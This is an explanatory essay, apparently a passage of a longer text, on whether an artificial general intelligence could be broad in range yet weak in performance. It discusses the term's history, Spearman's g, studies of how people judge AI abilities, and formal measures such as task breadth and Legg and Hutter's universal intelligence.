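# Whether an artificial general intelligence could perform poorly

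## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI that could do the wide range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Most descriptions add, often without comment, that it would do this work at least as well as a person. They therefore combine two properties, how wide a system's range is and how well it performs within that range. The question is whether a machine could be general and still perform poorly.

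Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) ask almost exactly this question in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They write that people are used to the idea of savants, specialists who are very able at a specific set of tasks, but that few can readily picture "a general system that is not very intelligent", such as an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing harder.

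One reason to suspect that an intelligence could be general without performing at human level is that humans are the only known example of the two together. No other known animal learns such a variety of things that instinct did not prepare it for, and humans perform at human level by definition. With only one example, it is hard to tell which human traits come from generality and which are particular to humans.

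Some researchers would like a weak generalist to be possible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that limiting a system's resources might reduce its ability while leaving it general, and that this could make general systems safer. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) consider computer-controlled opponents for video games, where an algorithm that plays passably across many games of easy or medium difficulty would be more useful than one that excels at a few hard games and fails at many easy ones.

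### Tasks, performance, and narrow and general AI

In this field, a task is a piece of work that someone can set and then mark, such as translating a page, finding the way through a maze or winning a game of Go. Performance is how well a system does on a task, measured on a stated scale such as the percentage of right answers or the points won. Researchers often turn the score into a yes or no by choosing a performance bar, the score a system must reach to count as able to do the task. The result depends heavily on where they set the bar. A crude phrasebook program can pass if a translation only has to give a tourist the gist, but many bilingual people would fail if it had to be good enough for a publisher to print.

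Scores on different tasks also lack a common unit. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that 0.75 on one task almost never represents the same amount as 0.75 on another. Saying that a system "performs poorly" across the board therefore requires a standard from outside the tasks, and the most readily available one is human performance. A weak generalist, then, is a system that is general in some sense but performs well below a typical adult human. Its opposite, the strong specialist, performs very well on a few kinds of task and badly on the rest.

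"Human-level" is meaningful only when we specify which people and which tasks we mean. For example, a typical adult can't read a chest X-ray, so a program that matches typical adults at this task is useless, but one that matches radiologists is valuable.

AI systems that are strong at only one task are usually narrow AI. *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples. A system trained for one of these does well at it but cannot apply what it has learned to anything else. The entry describes AGI as the goal of a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains, and names "generality itself" as the distinguishing property. That definition sets no level of performance, unless the word "competence" is taken to imply one.

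### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared arms races between countries with fully automated factories and armies. He used the phrase to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace a human mind at nearly any point of an industrial or military operation. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle.

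Human level is part of this definition from the start, and the reason is fairly plain. Gubrud wanted to know what would happen once machines replaced people, and a machine that did people's jobs badly would not replace them. (The word "advanced" could be taken to leave room for a less advanced kind of AGI, but he was probably not thinking of one.)

The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI, "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", and were struggling to find a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it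 to the alternatives. He says the book was published in 2005, while IBM gives the date as 2007. Somebody pointed him to Gubrud's paper some years after publication.

Goertzel rejected the alternative term "strong AI," which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel also objected that the opposite of strong is weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it was strong at chess but could do nothing else.

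In his second objection, Goertzel distinguishes performance ("strong" or "weak") from range ("general" or "narrow"). He and Legg based the new name on range, so it could also cover something both general and weak, even though their book was about machines at human level or above. Goertzel came close to saying so himself. He writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others, and he mentions a later paper in which he defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree.

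Another of his reasons supports the opposite reading. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the common factor that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. IQ tests are supposed to measure it, and people with more of it score higher. Anyone who connects "general" with the g factor will expect a general machine to be clever.

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated with the direction of their field. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trace this frustration to specialised algorithms that did well on certain kinds of problems, sometimes better than any human, but could not generalise to other domains. They also say that a proper measure of generality could help recover what the G in AGI originally meant. The history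 only partly supports them. The complaint was about the range of problems AI could handle, but Gubrud's definition and the plan for the 2002 book both concerned human-level machines, so the tie to human ability is about as old as the term. Competing definitions since then have drawn on both generality and human ability.

### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" has at least three meanings. *Breadth* is the share or variety of tasks on which a system passes the performance bar. *Evenness* is the degree to which a system solves all tasks up to some difficulty and fails only on harder ones. *Learning capacity* is a system's ability to acquire skill in domains it was not prepared for.

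A system's measured breadth depends on the standard set for each task. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can add, subtract, multiply and divide well enough for the sums that come up in a shop, so by that standard its breadth across those four tasks is complete. If the standard is exact answers with twenty-digit numbers, the same calculator passes on none of them.

Multiplication alone can serve as the example for evenness. The largest product of two four-digit numbers is 9,999 × 9,999, or 99,980,001, which fits on the calculator's eight-digit display. The smallest product of two five-digit numbers is 10,000 × 10,000, or 100,000,000, which needs nine digits. So when both numbers have the same length, the calculator gets every product right for numbers of up to four digits but can't display any product of longer numbers.

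Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo observe that an ordinary calculator still counts as general for multiplication although it fails on numbers beyond its capacity, whereas a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as very general. If we gave the even-only calculator a twenty-digit display, it would be a strong specialist and the ordinary calculator a weak generalist. The even-only calculator could multiply two ten-digit even numbers, and at its best it would far outperform the ordinary one. But it still couldn't do 3 × 5, and it would handle only about a quarter of the pairs within its range, because both numbers have to be even.

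Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo distinguish specialised systems from general ones by the pattern of their failures. Whether a number is even has little to do with how hard it is to multiply, so if a machine's failures depend on that, it is a sign of specialisation. Numbers with more digits are harder to multiply, so failures that begin above a certain number of digits are evidence only of finite resources, which every machine has.

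An ordinary calculator cannot learn. We can imagine one that could learn new operations, such as calculating compound interest or working with calendar dates, from a few worked examples, but still couldn't handle more than eight digits. It would be general in the learning sense, at least within arithmetic, but still weak.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make a related distinction between *potential* general intelligence, the capability to learn skills and acquire knowledge in diverse domains, and *actual* general intelligence, which testers can measure on the skills a system already has, however it acquired them. Anyone who claims that a learning system performs poorly therefore needs to state when. The imagined calculator fails every question about compound interest on Monday, but by Friday it may pass all those that need no more than eight digits.

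### Describing one, building one, finding one

"Could an AGI perform poorly?" combines three questions: whether the idea of a weak generalist is self-contradictory, whether anyone could build one if not, and whether one already exists. Each question requires different evidence, and arguments about weak AGI go wrong when they use evidence relevant to one question to answer another.

Philosophers distinguish two ways of finding something conceivable. A person finds it negatively conceivable if they look for a contradiction in it and see none, and positively conceivable if they imagine a particular situation and, on reflection, recognise that situation as a case of it.

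Conceiving of something in the negative way, which means seeing no contradiction in it, is easy even when the thing is impossible. Somebody who doesn't know Euclid's proof will see no contradiction in the idea of a largest prime number, although there is one. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is an even better example, because mathematicians have so far ruled out neither the conjecture nor its denial, and one of the two is impossible. So a person who reports seeing no contradiction in a weak AGI tells us more about how far they have looked than about whether a weak AGI is possible.

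Positive imagining is stronger evidence of possibility, provided that the imagined case stays coherent when its details are filled in. An assistant that does only simple things might book appointments, sort receipts, give directions to the station and read out a recipe, each about as well as a sensible ten-year-old, but be unable to draft a contract or find the fault in a long program. That description contains no obvious contradiction, but it leaves open whether the assistant can also do simple tasks that nobody thought to list. If it can, something in it must cope with novelty, and we would need to explain why that ability stops at simple tasks. If it can't, a critic can fairly say that we have imagined a range of narrow programs sharing one interface, with no capacity to learn, rather than a general intelligence.

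A system can be coherent in concept but impossible to build. A spacecraft that travels faster than light, for example, is easy to picture, but known physics forbids it. Showing that a weak generalist could be built requires theory about the resources that learning and computation need, proofs about particular designs, or a working prototype. Showing that one exists requires measuring its performance, with the tasks, the required standard and the comparison group all stated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made this last kind of claim in 2021 when they remarked that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, were "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks". Their claim applies to the models of that year.

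If a weak generalist exists, then one can be built and its description isn't contradictory. The eight-digit calculator therefore shows that breadth and evenness can go with low performance within arithmetic, though it shows nothing about learning capacity or any wider domain. These inferences don't work in reverse. For example, if no laboratory has a weak generalist today, it doesn't follow that nobody could make one, because laboratories may be trying to make strong systems instead.

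If the idea were really contradictory, the answer to all three questions would be no. The contradiction would have to lie in the combination of properties, not just in the wording. Defining AGI as having human-level performance makes "weak AGI" a contradiction in terms, but it does not affect whether the assistant that books appointments and sorts receipts is possible.

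## Why generality seems to imply strength

Even people who leave human-level performance out of the definition of AGI may feel that any general machine would have to be capable. This feeling comes from facts about people, a common picture of how AI progresses, and the way people judge what others can do.

### Only one clear example

Most people who try to picture a general intelligence will picture a human, because that is the only clear case they know. *Position* (2024), a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, connects this with research on anthropomorphism. It quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who describe knowledge about humans as a "readily accessible base for induction about the properties of unknown agents". The paper extends the point to AI experts, who feel pressure to seem competent with systems whose inner workings they can't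 see.

Generalizing from humans is reasonable when we have no other examples, but it can mislead. Every general intelligence we know of has a liver, but nobody concludes that a general machine would need one, because we know what livers do. We know much less about what makes a mind general, so it is harder to say whether the human level of ability is part of generality or just happens to accompany it in humans.

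Human performance probably has causes other than generality. People are born with specialized mechanisms for seeing, walking, throwing things and reading each other's faces, and an adult has also had about twenty years of practice. A machine that could learn unfamiliar subjects as people do, but lacked these mechanisms and the practice, would do worse than people at many tasks. This assumes that the ability to learn can be separated from the specialized mechanisms, which nobody has shown, and people may do geometry partly with the same mechanisms they use to see.

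In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that humans are the only example of general intelligence. They write that apes presumably have it too, despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes aren't the standard for AGI. If apes do count, some general intelligences already perform far below human level, and the intuition that generality implies strength is false. But someone who thinks generality requires human-like learning will deny that apes count, so the example won't settle the question until both sides agree on what "general" means.

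### Test scores that rise together

The *g* factor goes back more than a century to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who inferred it from positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relation. Here are the marks of five invented pupils:

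| Pupil | French | Maths | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Cal | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Dee | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Eve | 80 | 70 | 80 |

French correlates with maths at 0.8 and with music at 0.8, and maths correlates with music at 0.7. Spearman took *g* to be a single hidden factor behind patterns like this. If each mark depends partly on *g* and partly on things peculiar to the subject, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their correlations with *g*. Here *g* would correlate at about 0.96 with French and 0.84 with each of the other two, since 0.96 × 0.84 is about 0.8 and 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. (Three subjects are too few to test the theory, because three unknown numbers will usually fit three correlations.)

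Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' French and English marks. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one mark that the other predicts, which is about 45%, not the 67% people sometimes assume. English marks therefore left more than half of the variation in French marks unexplained.

The larger mistake is to treat *g* as a measure of how general a person's mind is. Psychologists calculate *g* entirely from differences between people. If we took 35 marks off every score in the table, Ann would have 5 in French and Eve would have 45. The whole class would be weak, but the correlations and *g* would stay the same. If we added Mandarin, in which all five pupils score zero, it would drop out of the calculation because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. We could add a thousand more subjects that nobody in the class can do, and *g* would look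 just as strong.

If the class consisted of five copies of Eve, nobody could calculate a *g* for it, because its members wouldn't differ. Yet each of them would be exactly as versatile as Eve was before. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the general point that *g* is a feature of the sampled population and doesn't measure the generality of any one member. They also point out that testers leave out questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because such questions reveal no differences. But to find out whether a particular individual is general, we would want plenty of very easy questions, since failing some of them is a sign of specialisation.

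Spearman's theory allows for weak generalists. If a common factor contributes to every task, someone with very little of it should do rather badly at everything, a profile that the intuition rules out. Spearman also proposed that *g* is stronger in less able groups than in more able ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this hypothesis controversial, but if it is right, abilities correlate most strongly among the people who perform worst.

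### One scale from narrow AI to superintelligence

Many writers picture AI as climbing a single scale, with narrow AI near the bottom, general intelligence beginning at about human level, and superintelligence, which exceeds humans at practically everything, at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find this linear picture in the work of Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The scale has no place for an AI that is general but weak, because everything below human level counts as narrow.

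Those labels mix up range and performance. People who hold the linear picture rank Deep Blue below humans because its range is narrow, but they rank superintelligence above humans mainly because it would perform better.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human-level" is a poor mark on a scale. The mark shifts. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, then decided it wasn't enough. The mark also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Humans learn to speak easily, but they have a tiny working memory and are slow at arithmetic, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

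Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the scale itself because its scores depend on how tasks are weighted. To give each system one number, we would have to divide all intellectual work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and combine the scores. Suppose system A scores 90 on legal questions and 20 on spatial puzzles, while system B scores 50 on both. A scores higher overall if legal questions carry more than three-sevenths of the weight, and lower if they carry less. We can't determine the right weight from the systems themselves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any model that puts a system at 3.56, another about equally plausible model will give a very different result.

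If a single capacity underlay all these tasks, each task could be weighted by how much it depended on that capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room and grasping a cup both take very complex processing, but they see no clear reason to put these abilities in a single construct with solving verbal puzzles. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that humans have a set of more specific intellectual abilities. IQ tests don't provide a suitable scale either, since language models already score above the human average on them and hardly anyone takes that as proof of AGI.

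An alternative proposal is that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and that it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Under this definition, generality varies by degree along many dimensions, and a system can be general but weak.

If every overall score is arbitrary, however, then so is the claim that an AGI performs poorly overall. One kind of comparison avoids this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) say that one model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. The dominating model then scores at least as well whatever weights we choose, as long as both models face the same questions. So if a typical adult could do everything a machine could do and much more, we could call the machine weak without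 choosing any weights. But the adult does not dominate a machine that has even one superhuman skill, such as doing long division in a microsecond.

A single scale still has some merit. If scores on different tasks correlate strongly, most sensible weightings will rank systems in nearly the same order, and a single number will lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the lost information only if the correlations are weak, and researchers can measure those correlations in AI models as well as in people. The two also grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. A rough scale may therefore be good enough for comparing a chess program with a person, though it would help little in comparing A with B.

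Even a perfect scale wouldn't rule out a weak generalist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the linear picture to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but they needn't take the same path. Similarly, a machine could reach a quarter of the human score by doing a little of everything or by doing one thing superbly, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

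### What people infer from right and wrong answers

We expect someone who can solve a university physics problem to be able to do primary-school sums. Vafa and colleagues studied how people apply such expectations to language models. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and history to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change it and focused on those. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

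Vafa and colleagues then used the trained model to predict how people would react to 10,000 new pairs. It predicted that people would revise their estimates, on average, 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour probably wouldn't change people's estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. They warn that the pattern doesn't hold for every pair. Still, it makes sense as a rule for judging people, because almost everyone who can do physics can also add.

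The rule works less well for machines. Respondents who saw Meta's language model Llama-2 correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed at the arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations fitted the answers of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, had the best fit when users needed 50% confidence before relying on a model and the worst when they needed 99%, though the eight scores were very close at that level. These models are old now, but people's habits of inference matter more here. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) similarly found that people expect tasks to be as hard for AI as they are for humans, so they read too much into a failure at something humans find easy.

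People tend to assume that anything able to do a hard task can also do easier ones. This assumption gives them no reason to rule out a weak generalist. A machine that does every easy task and no hard one is consistent with it, because the machine never succeeds at something hard while failing at something easier. A strong specialist does violate the assumption, yet people easily imagine one.

A better explanation may be that people expect machines to be good to begin with. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of twelve trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of another participant, either a person or an AI system of about the same accuracy. On average, workers who never learned the true scores estimated that the AI scored 3.0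 points higher than they did, but that another person scored only 0.8 points higher.

Other workers did see the true scores after each set. They still expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Anyone who already assumes that machines are capable, and that a machine good at one thing is good at others, will easily take "general AI" to mean "good at everything". People expect computers to do well at trivia, though, so the gap might be smaller for a task such as consoling a friend.

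People also carry their opinion of an AI from one kind of work to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment with 240 people and a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with a different accuracy for each. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because if a system's abilities correlate at all, how well it checks grammar is some evidence of how well it plans trips.

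Expectations of this kind don't always affect what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Some participants saw it fail at the simplest diagrams, and others at the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. According to a questionnaire, however, failures at simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures at complex ones did.

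The tool's pattern of errors was easy to see because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept a very unhuman pattern of ability if it is clear enough, as with calculators. So people may start by assuming that machines find the same things hard as we do, then drop that assumption once they can see how a particular machine behaves.

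People also seem to value generality in itself. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught volunteers a simple programming language and showed them pairs of programs steering a robot through the same maze. In some pairs, the programs were equally long and the robots behaved identically, in one case both driving forward into a wall, but one program would have solved far more mazes than the other. Asked which of these programs was better, with no definition of "better", volunteers chose the more general one 62% of the time. A second experiment with new pairs produced the same figure.

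A majority of 62% is modest when guessing would give 50%, and far more people preferred a faster program to a slower one. But the result suggests that people hear "general" partly as praise, even for a program that has just failed. Bigelow and Ullman also speculate that people may have been estimating which program could solve more complicated mazes, rather than which solved more mazes. If so, the volunteers were inferring strength from range without noticing, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

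### Savants, and who their opposite might be

People find it easy to imagine strength without generality because they have met or heard of savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention Kim Peek, the model for the film *Rain Man*, and people who can name the day of the week for any date across decades or even centuries. They add that many autistic people dislike the label because it feeds a stereotype that most of them don't fit. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant systems" for chatbots that far exceed humans at some things and fall well short at others.

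Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out an asymmetry: there are films about savants, but none about people with the opposite profile, whose abilities are broad but weak. The closest familiar figure is the jack of all trades, but he is a competent adult who can mend a roof and a tap, though not as well as a roofer or a plumber. Specialists are also easier to notice. One astonishing feat is enough to make someone a savant, whereas a person would have to do many ordinary things before anyone noticed their range.

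A child fits the definition of a weak generalist quite well. A six-year-old can talk, draw, count, tell lies and pick up the rules of a new game, and does nearly all of it worse than an adult. Perhaps children don't come to mind as examples because their weakness is temporary. Someone who thinks generality implies strength could reply that children are general because they have a strong ability to learn, which they haven't finished using. But if "general" means able to do many kinds of things, a six-year-old is already general, so the reply works only if the word means learning capacity.

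### A correlation in one species

The intuition is fairly sound for judging people. In the table of marks, Cal, Dee and Eve score at least 60 in every subject, while Ann and Ben don't reach 60 in any. The pupils with the widest range are also the strongest, and something similar tends to happen wherever scores correlate. But this result depends on the pass mark. If we lower it to 40, all five pupils pass everything, and Ben, with an average of 43, has as wide a range as Eve.

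The human evidence, then, supports only a correlation between abilities within one species, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same complaint about using IQ tests on machines. Correlations within a species are a poor guide to anything outside it. People with longer legs tend to have longer arms, because both depend on how much the whole body grows, and the same is probably true of kangaroos. But estimating a kangaroo's arm length from its legs using the human figures would give a badly wrong answer.

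## Generality as the range of tasks done above a set bar

People most often call a system general because it can do many kinds of things. In this sense, its generality is its breadth, the share of tasks on which it reaches a set performance bar. Suppose two systems take the same ten tests, each scored out of 100. System A scores 30 on every test, while system B scores 95 on two and 5 on the other eight.

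| Bar | Tests A passes | Tests B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 |

A is broader than B at every bar above 5 and up to 30, and B is broader at every bar above 30 and up to 95, though neither system changes as the bar moves. Anyone who sets the bar at 50, perhaps because a typical adult scores 50, has therefore ruled out A before looking at its results.

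Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formal version of this definition as the first of nine conditions for AGI. We draw a task at random from a stated distribution, which sets how likely each task is. The probability that the system's score reaches a threshold θ must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate we tolerate. If the ten tests are equally likely and δ is 0.1, a system has to pass at least nine of them, so A meets the condition at a threshold of 20 and B doesn't. Majumdar also limits the system's computing power, memory, time and tools. Such limits matter for people too, since someone with a calculator can pass arithmetic tests that they would fail without one.

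Majumdar's condition doesn't set a value for θ. He rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI, partly because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that there is no single human standard.

The bar can't be zero, though, because then everything would pass. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, point out that a rock has no potential to play tennis, so it can't be said to play extremely badly. But Barack and Jaegle set the minimum low. Someone whose pancakes are misshapen and barely edible can still make pancakes, and in their view intelligence covers everything "from some minimal threshold of dismal performance to whatever is optimal".

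The intuition that generality implies strength is partly right, because a system with no ability can't pass the bar on any task and so can't be general. But it follows only that the bar must be above zero, not that it must be at human level.

Breadth also depends on how we count tasks. If we split each of the two tests that B passes into ten smaller tests, and B does equally well on all of them, it passes 20 tests out of 28 at a bar of 50. Its breadth rises from 20% to 71%, although its abilities haven't changed. A's breadth at a bar of 20 stays at 100% however we divide the tests, as long as it scores 30 on every piece.

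### The guesser

If the bar is low, a system can pass tests without any skill in what they cover. Take ten multiple-choice tests, each with 100 questions and four options per question. A program that picks options at random will score about 25% on each, give or take a few points. With a bar of 20%, it will pass about nine of the ten on average, which gives it a breadth of about 90%. It would do about as well on any other tests of this kind, in any subject or language.

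We can exclude a system that only guesses if we correct its scores for chance. We subtract the average score from guessing, then divide by the difference between that average and a perfect score. For questions with four options, the corrected score is (score − 25) ÷ 75, so 25% becomes 0%, 40% becomes 20%, and 100% stays the same. The guessing system will then fall below any bar set comfortably above zero.

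A system that scored 30% on these tests, as A did on its own, would have a corrected score of less than 7%. A guesser gets 30 or more of the 100 questions right about 15% of the time, so a single test can't distinguish the system from a guesser. All ten tests together can, because a guesser gets 300 or more of the 1,000 questions right less than once in a thousand attempts. A system can therefore have a real ability across many subjects that is too weak to detect in any one of them.

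A program can score better than random guessing without understanding anything. If the person who wrote the tests puts the right answer third 35% of the time, a program that always picks the third option will have a corrected score of 13%. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a player predicts how many heads two tossed coins will show. Random guesses of zero, one or two are right a third of the time, but a player who always says "one" is right half the time. A stricter baseline than random guessing is the best score a program could get without reading the questions.

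Correcting for guessing doesn't work on some tasks. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complicated environment that gives an agent the maximum reward whatever it does. No agent can score higher there than one that guesses, so the task doesn't measure ability and we should leave it out.

We could also exclude the guesser by requiring that a system's answers depend on the questions. To test this, we could change a question so that a different option becomes correct and see whether the system's answer changes too. Barack and Jaegle come close to this idea when they describe intelligence as a disposition, like that of a student who is good at maths and could solve problems they haven't seen before. But the guesser would also keep its 25% on tests it hasn't seen, so a stable score isn't enough. It may be better to say that the guesser ticks boxes and, like the rock on the tennis court, never attempts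 the task of answering the questions.

Legg and Hutter put no conditions on how an agent works inside, but they want to separate intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no at that point and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore judge agents by the reward they can expect on average. This discounts a single lucky escape but not the guesser's 25%, which is its expected score.

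Neither remedy excludes weak generalists. A system that reads every question and gets 40% right passes both tests, although many people would do much better.

### One number for every environment

A single number for a system's intelligence is often convenient, but it usually mixes breadth with performance. The simplest such number is the average score, which is 30 for A and 23 for B. This is also the average breadth over every possible bar from 0 to 100. B passes all ten tests at bars up to 5, two tests at bars above 5 and up to 95, and none at higher bars, and (5 × 100%) + (90 × 20%) = 23. Averaging therefore removes the information we needed about how breadth changes with the bar.

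Legg and Hutter's measure is a more ambitious average. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards. Their formula is:

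Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action |
| μ | One environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after what has happened so far |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
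| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The instruction to add up weight × expected reward over all the environments |
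| Υ(π) | The result, which Legg and Hutter call the universal intelligence of π |

The weights must differ because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an IQ test.

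The universal intelligence formula can give the same score to two agents that differ in breadth. With only three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an agent with expected rewards of 1, 0 and 0 scores 1/2, and so does an agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in each. At a bar of 0.4, the second agent is broader because it meets the bar in all three environments, while the first meets it in one. At a bar of 0.75, the first agent is broader because it still meets the bar in one environment, while the second meets it in none.

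Specialists usually do badly on this measure because it covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, which earns a very high reward at chess. But chess is complex, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. They compare it with "a general but simple agent", which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did next and what reward followed. When this agent sees something familiar, 90% of the time it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it takes a random one. Legg and Hutter conclude that the simple agent has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue.

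Their simple agent is a weak generalist. It does better than random behaviour in almost every environment, because almost all of them have some pattern it can use, but it misses patterns a small child would notice. In one environment, an agent gets a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down". The simple agent can't learn to alternate because its table doesn't record its own previous action. In another, an agent gets a small reward straight away for resting at the bottom of a playground slide. Climbing up earns nothing, but sliding down afterwards earns a much bigger reward. The simple agent mostly stays at the bottom.

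The ranking is an informal argument, since nobody can compute K exactly, and it depends partly on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter say that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, which hardly matters for very long programs. Goertzel and Monroe object in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017) that the choice of computer does matter for the medium-sized problems that real intelligence deals with. Twenty extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. On a computer designed to describe chess in very few bits, Deep Blue might come out ahead.

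A very high Υ does imply breadth, because an agent could get one only by doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, just as a student can average 100 only by getting 100 in everything. But very different agents can get the same mid-range Υ.

It therefore makes sense to report generality separately. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) adapts Legg and Hutter's approach to the goals and environments that a real system is likely to meet. It defines one measure of how well a system achieves its goals, another that also accounts for the computing resources the system uses, and a third, degree of generality, to separate general AI from narrow AI.

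As an illustration, we can calculate a separate number with the method political scientists use to count the effective number of parties in a parliament (this is not Goertzel's own formula). We divide each of a system's scores by their total, square the results, add them up and take the reciprocal. This gives 10 effective tasks for A and about 2.9 for B. In the example with three environments, it gives 1 for the specialist and 3 for the mediocre agent.

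The number of effective tasks does not depend on the level of performance. If A scored 3 on every test instead of 30, it would still have 10 effective tasks. If it scored 0 on every test, the number would be undefined, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. This again fits the idea that a general system needs some ability. The guesser would also get nearly 10, so we would still have to correct for chance first. Unlike difficulty-based measures, the number does not reflect whether the tasks a system fails are the harder ones.

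### The claim that nothing is general

Several researchers reject the assumption we have made so far, that some systems are general. They argue that nothing is general, including humans. If they are right, the ideas of weak and strong AGI are both empty.

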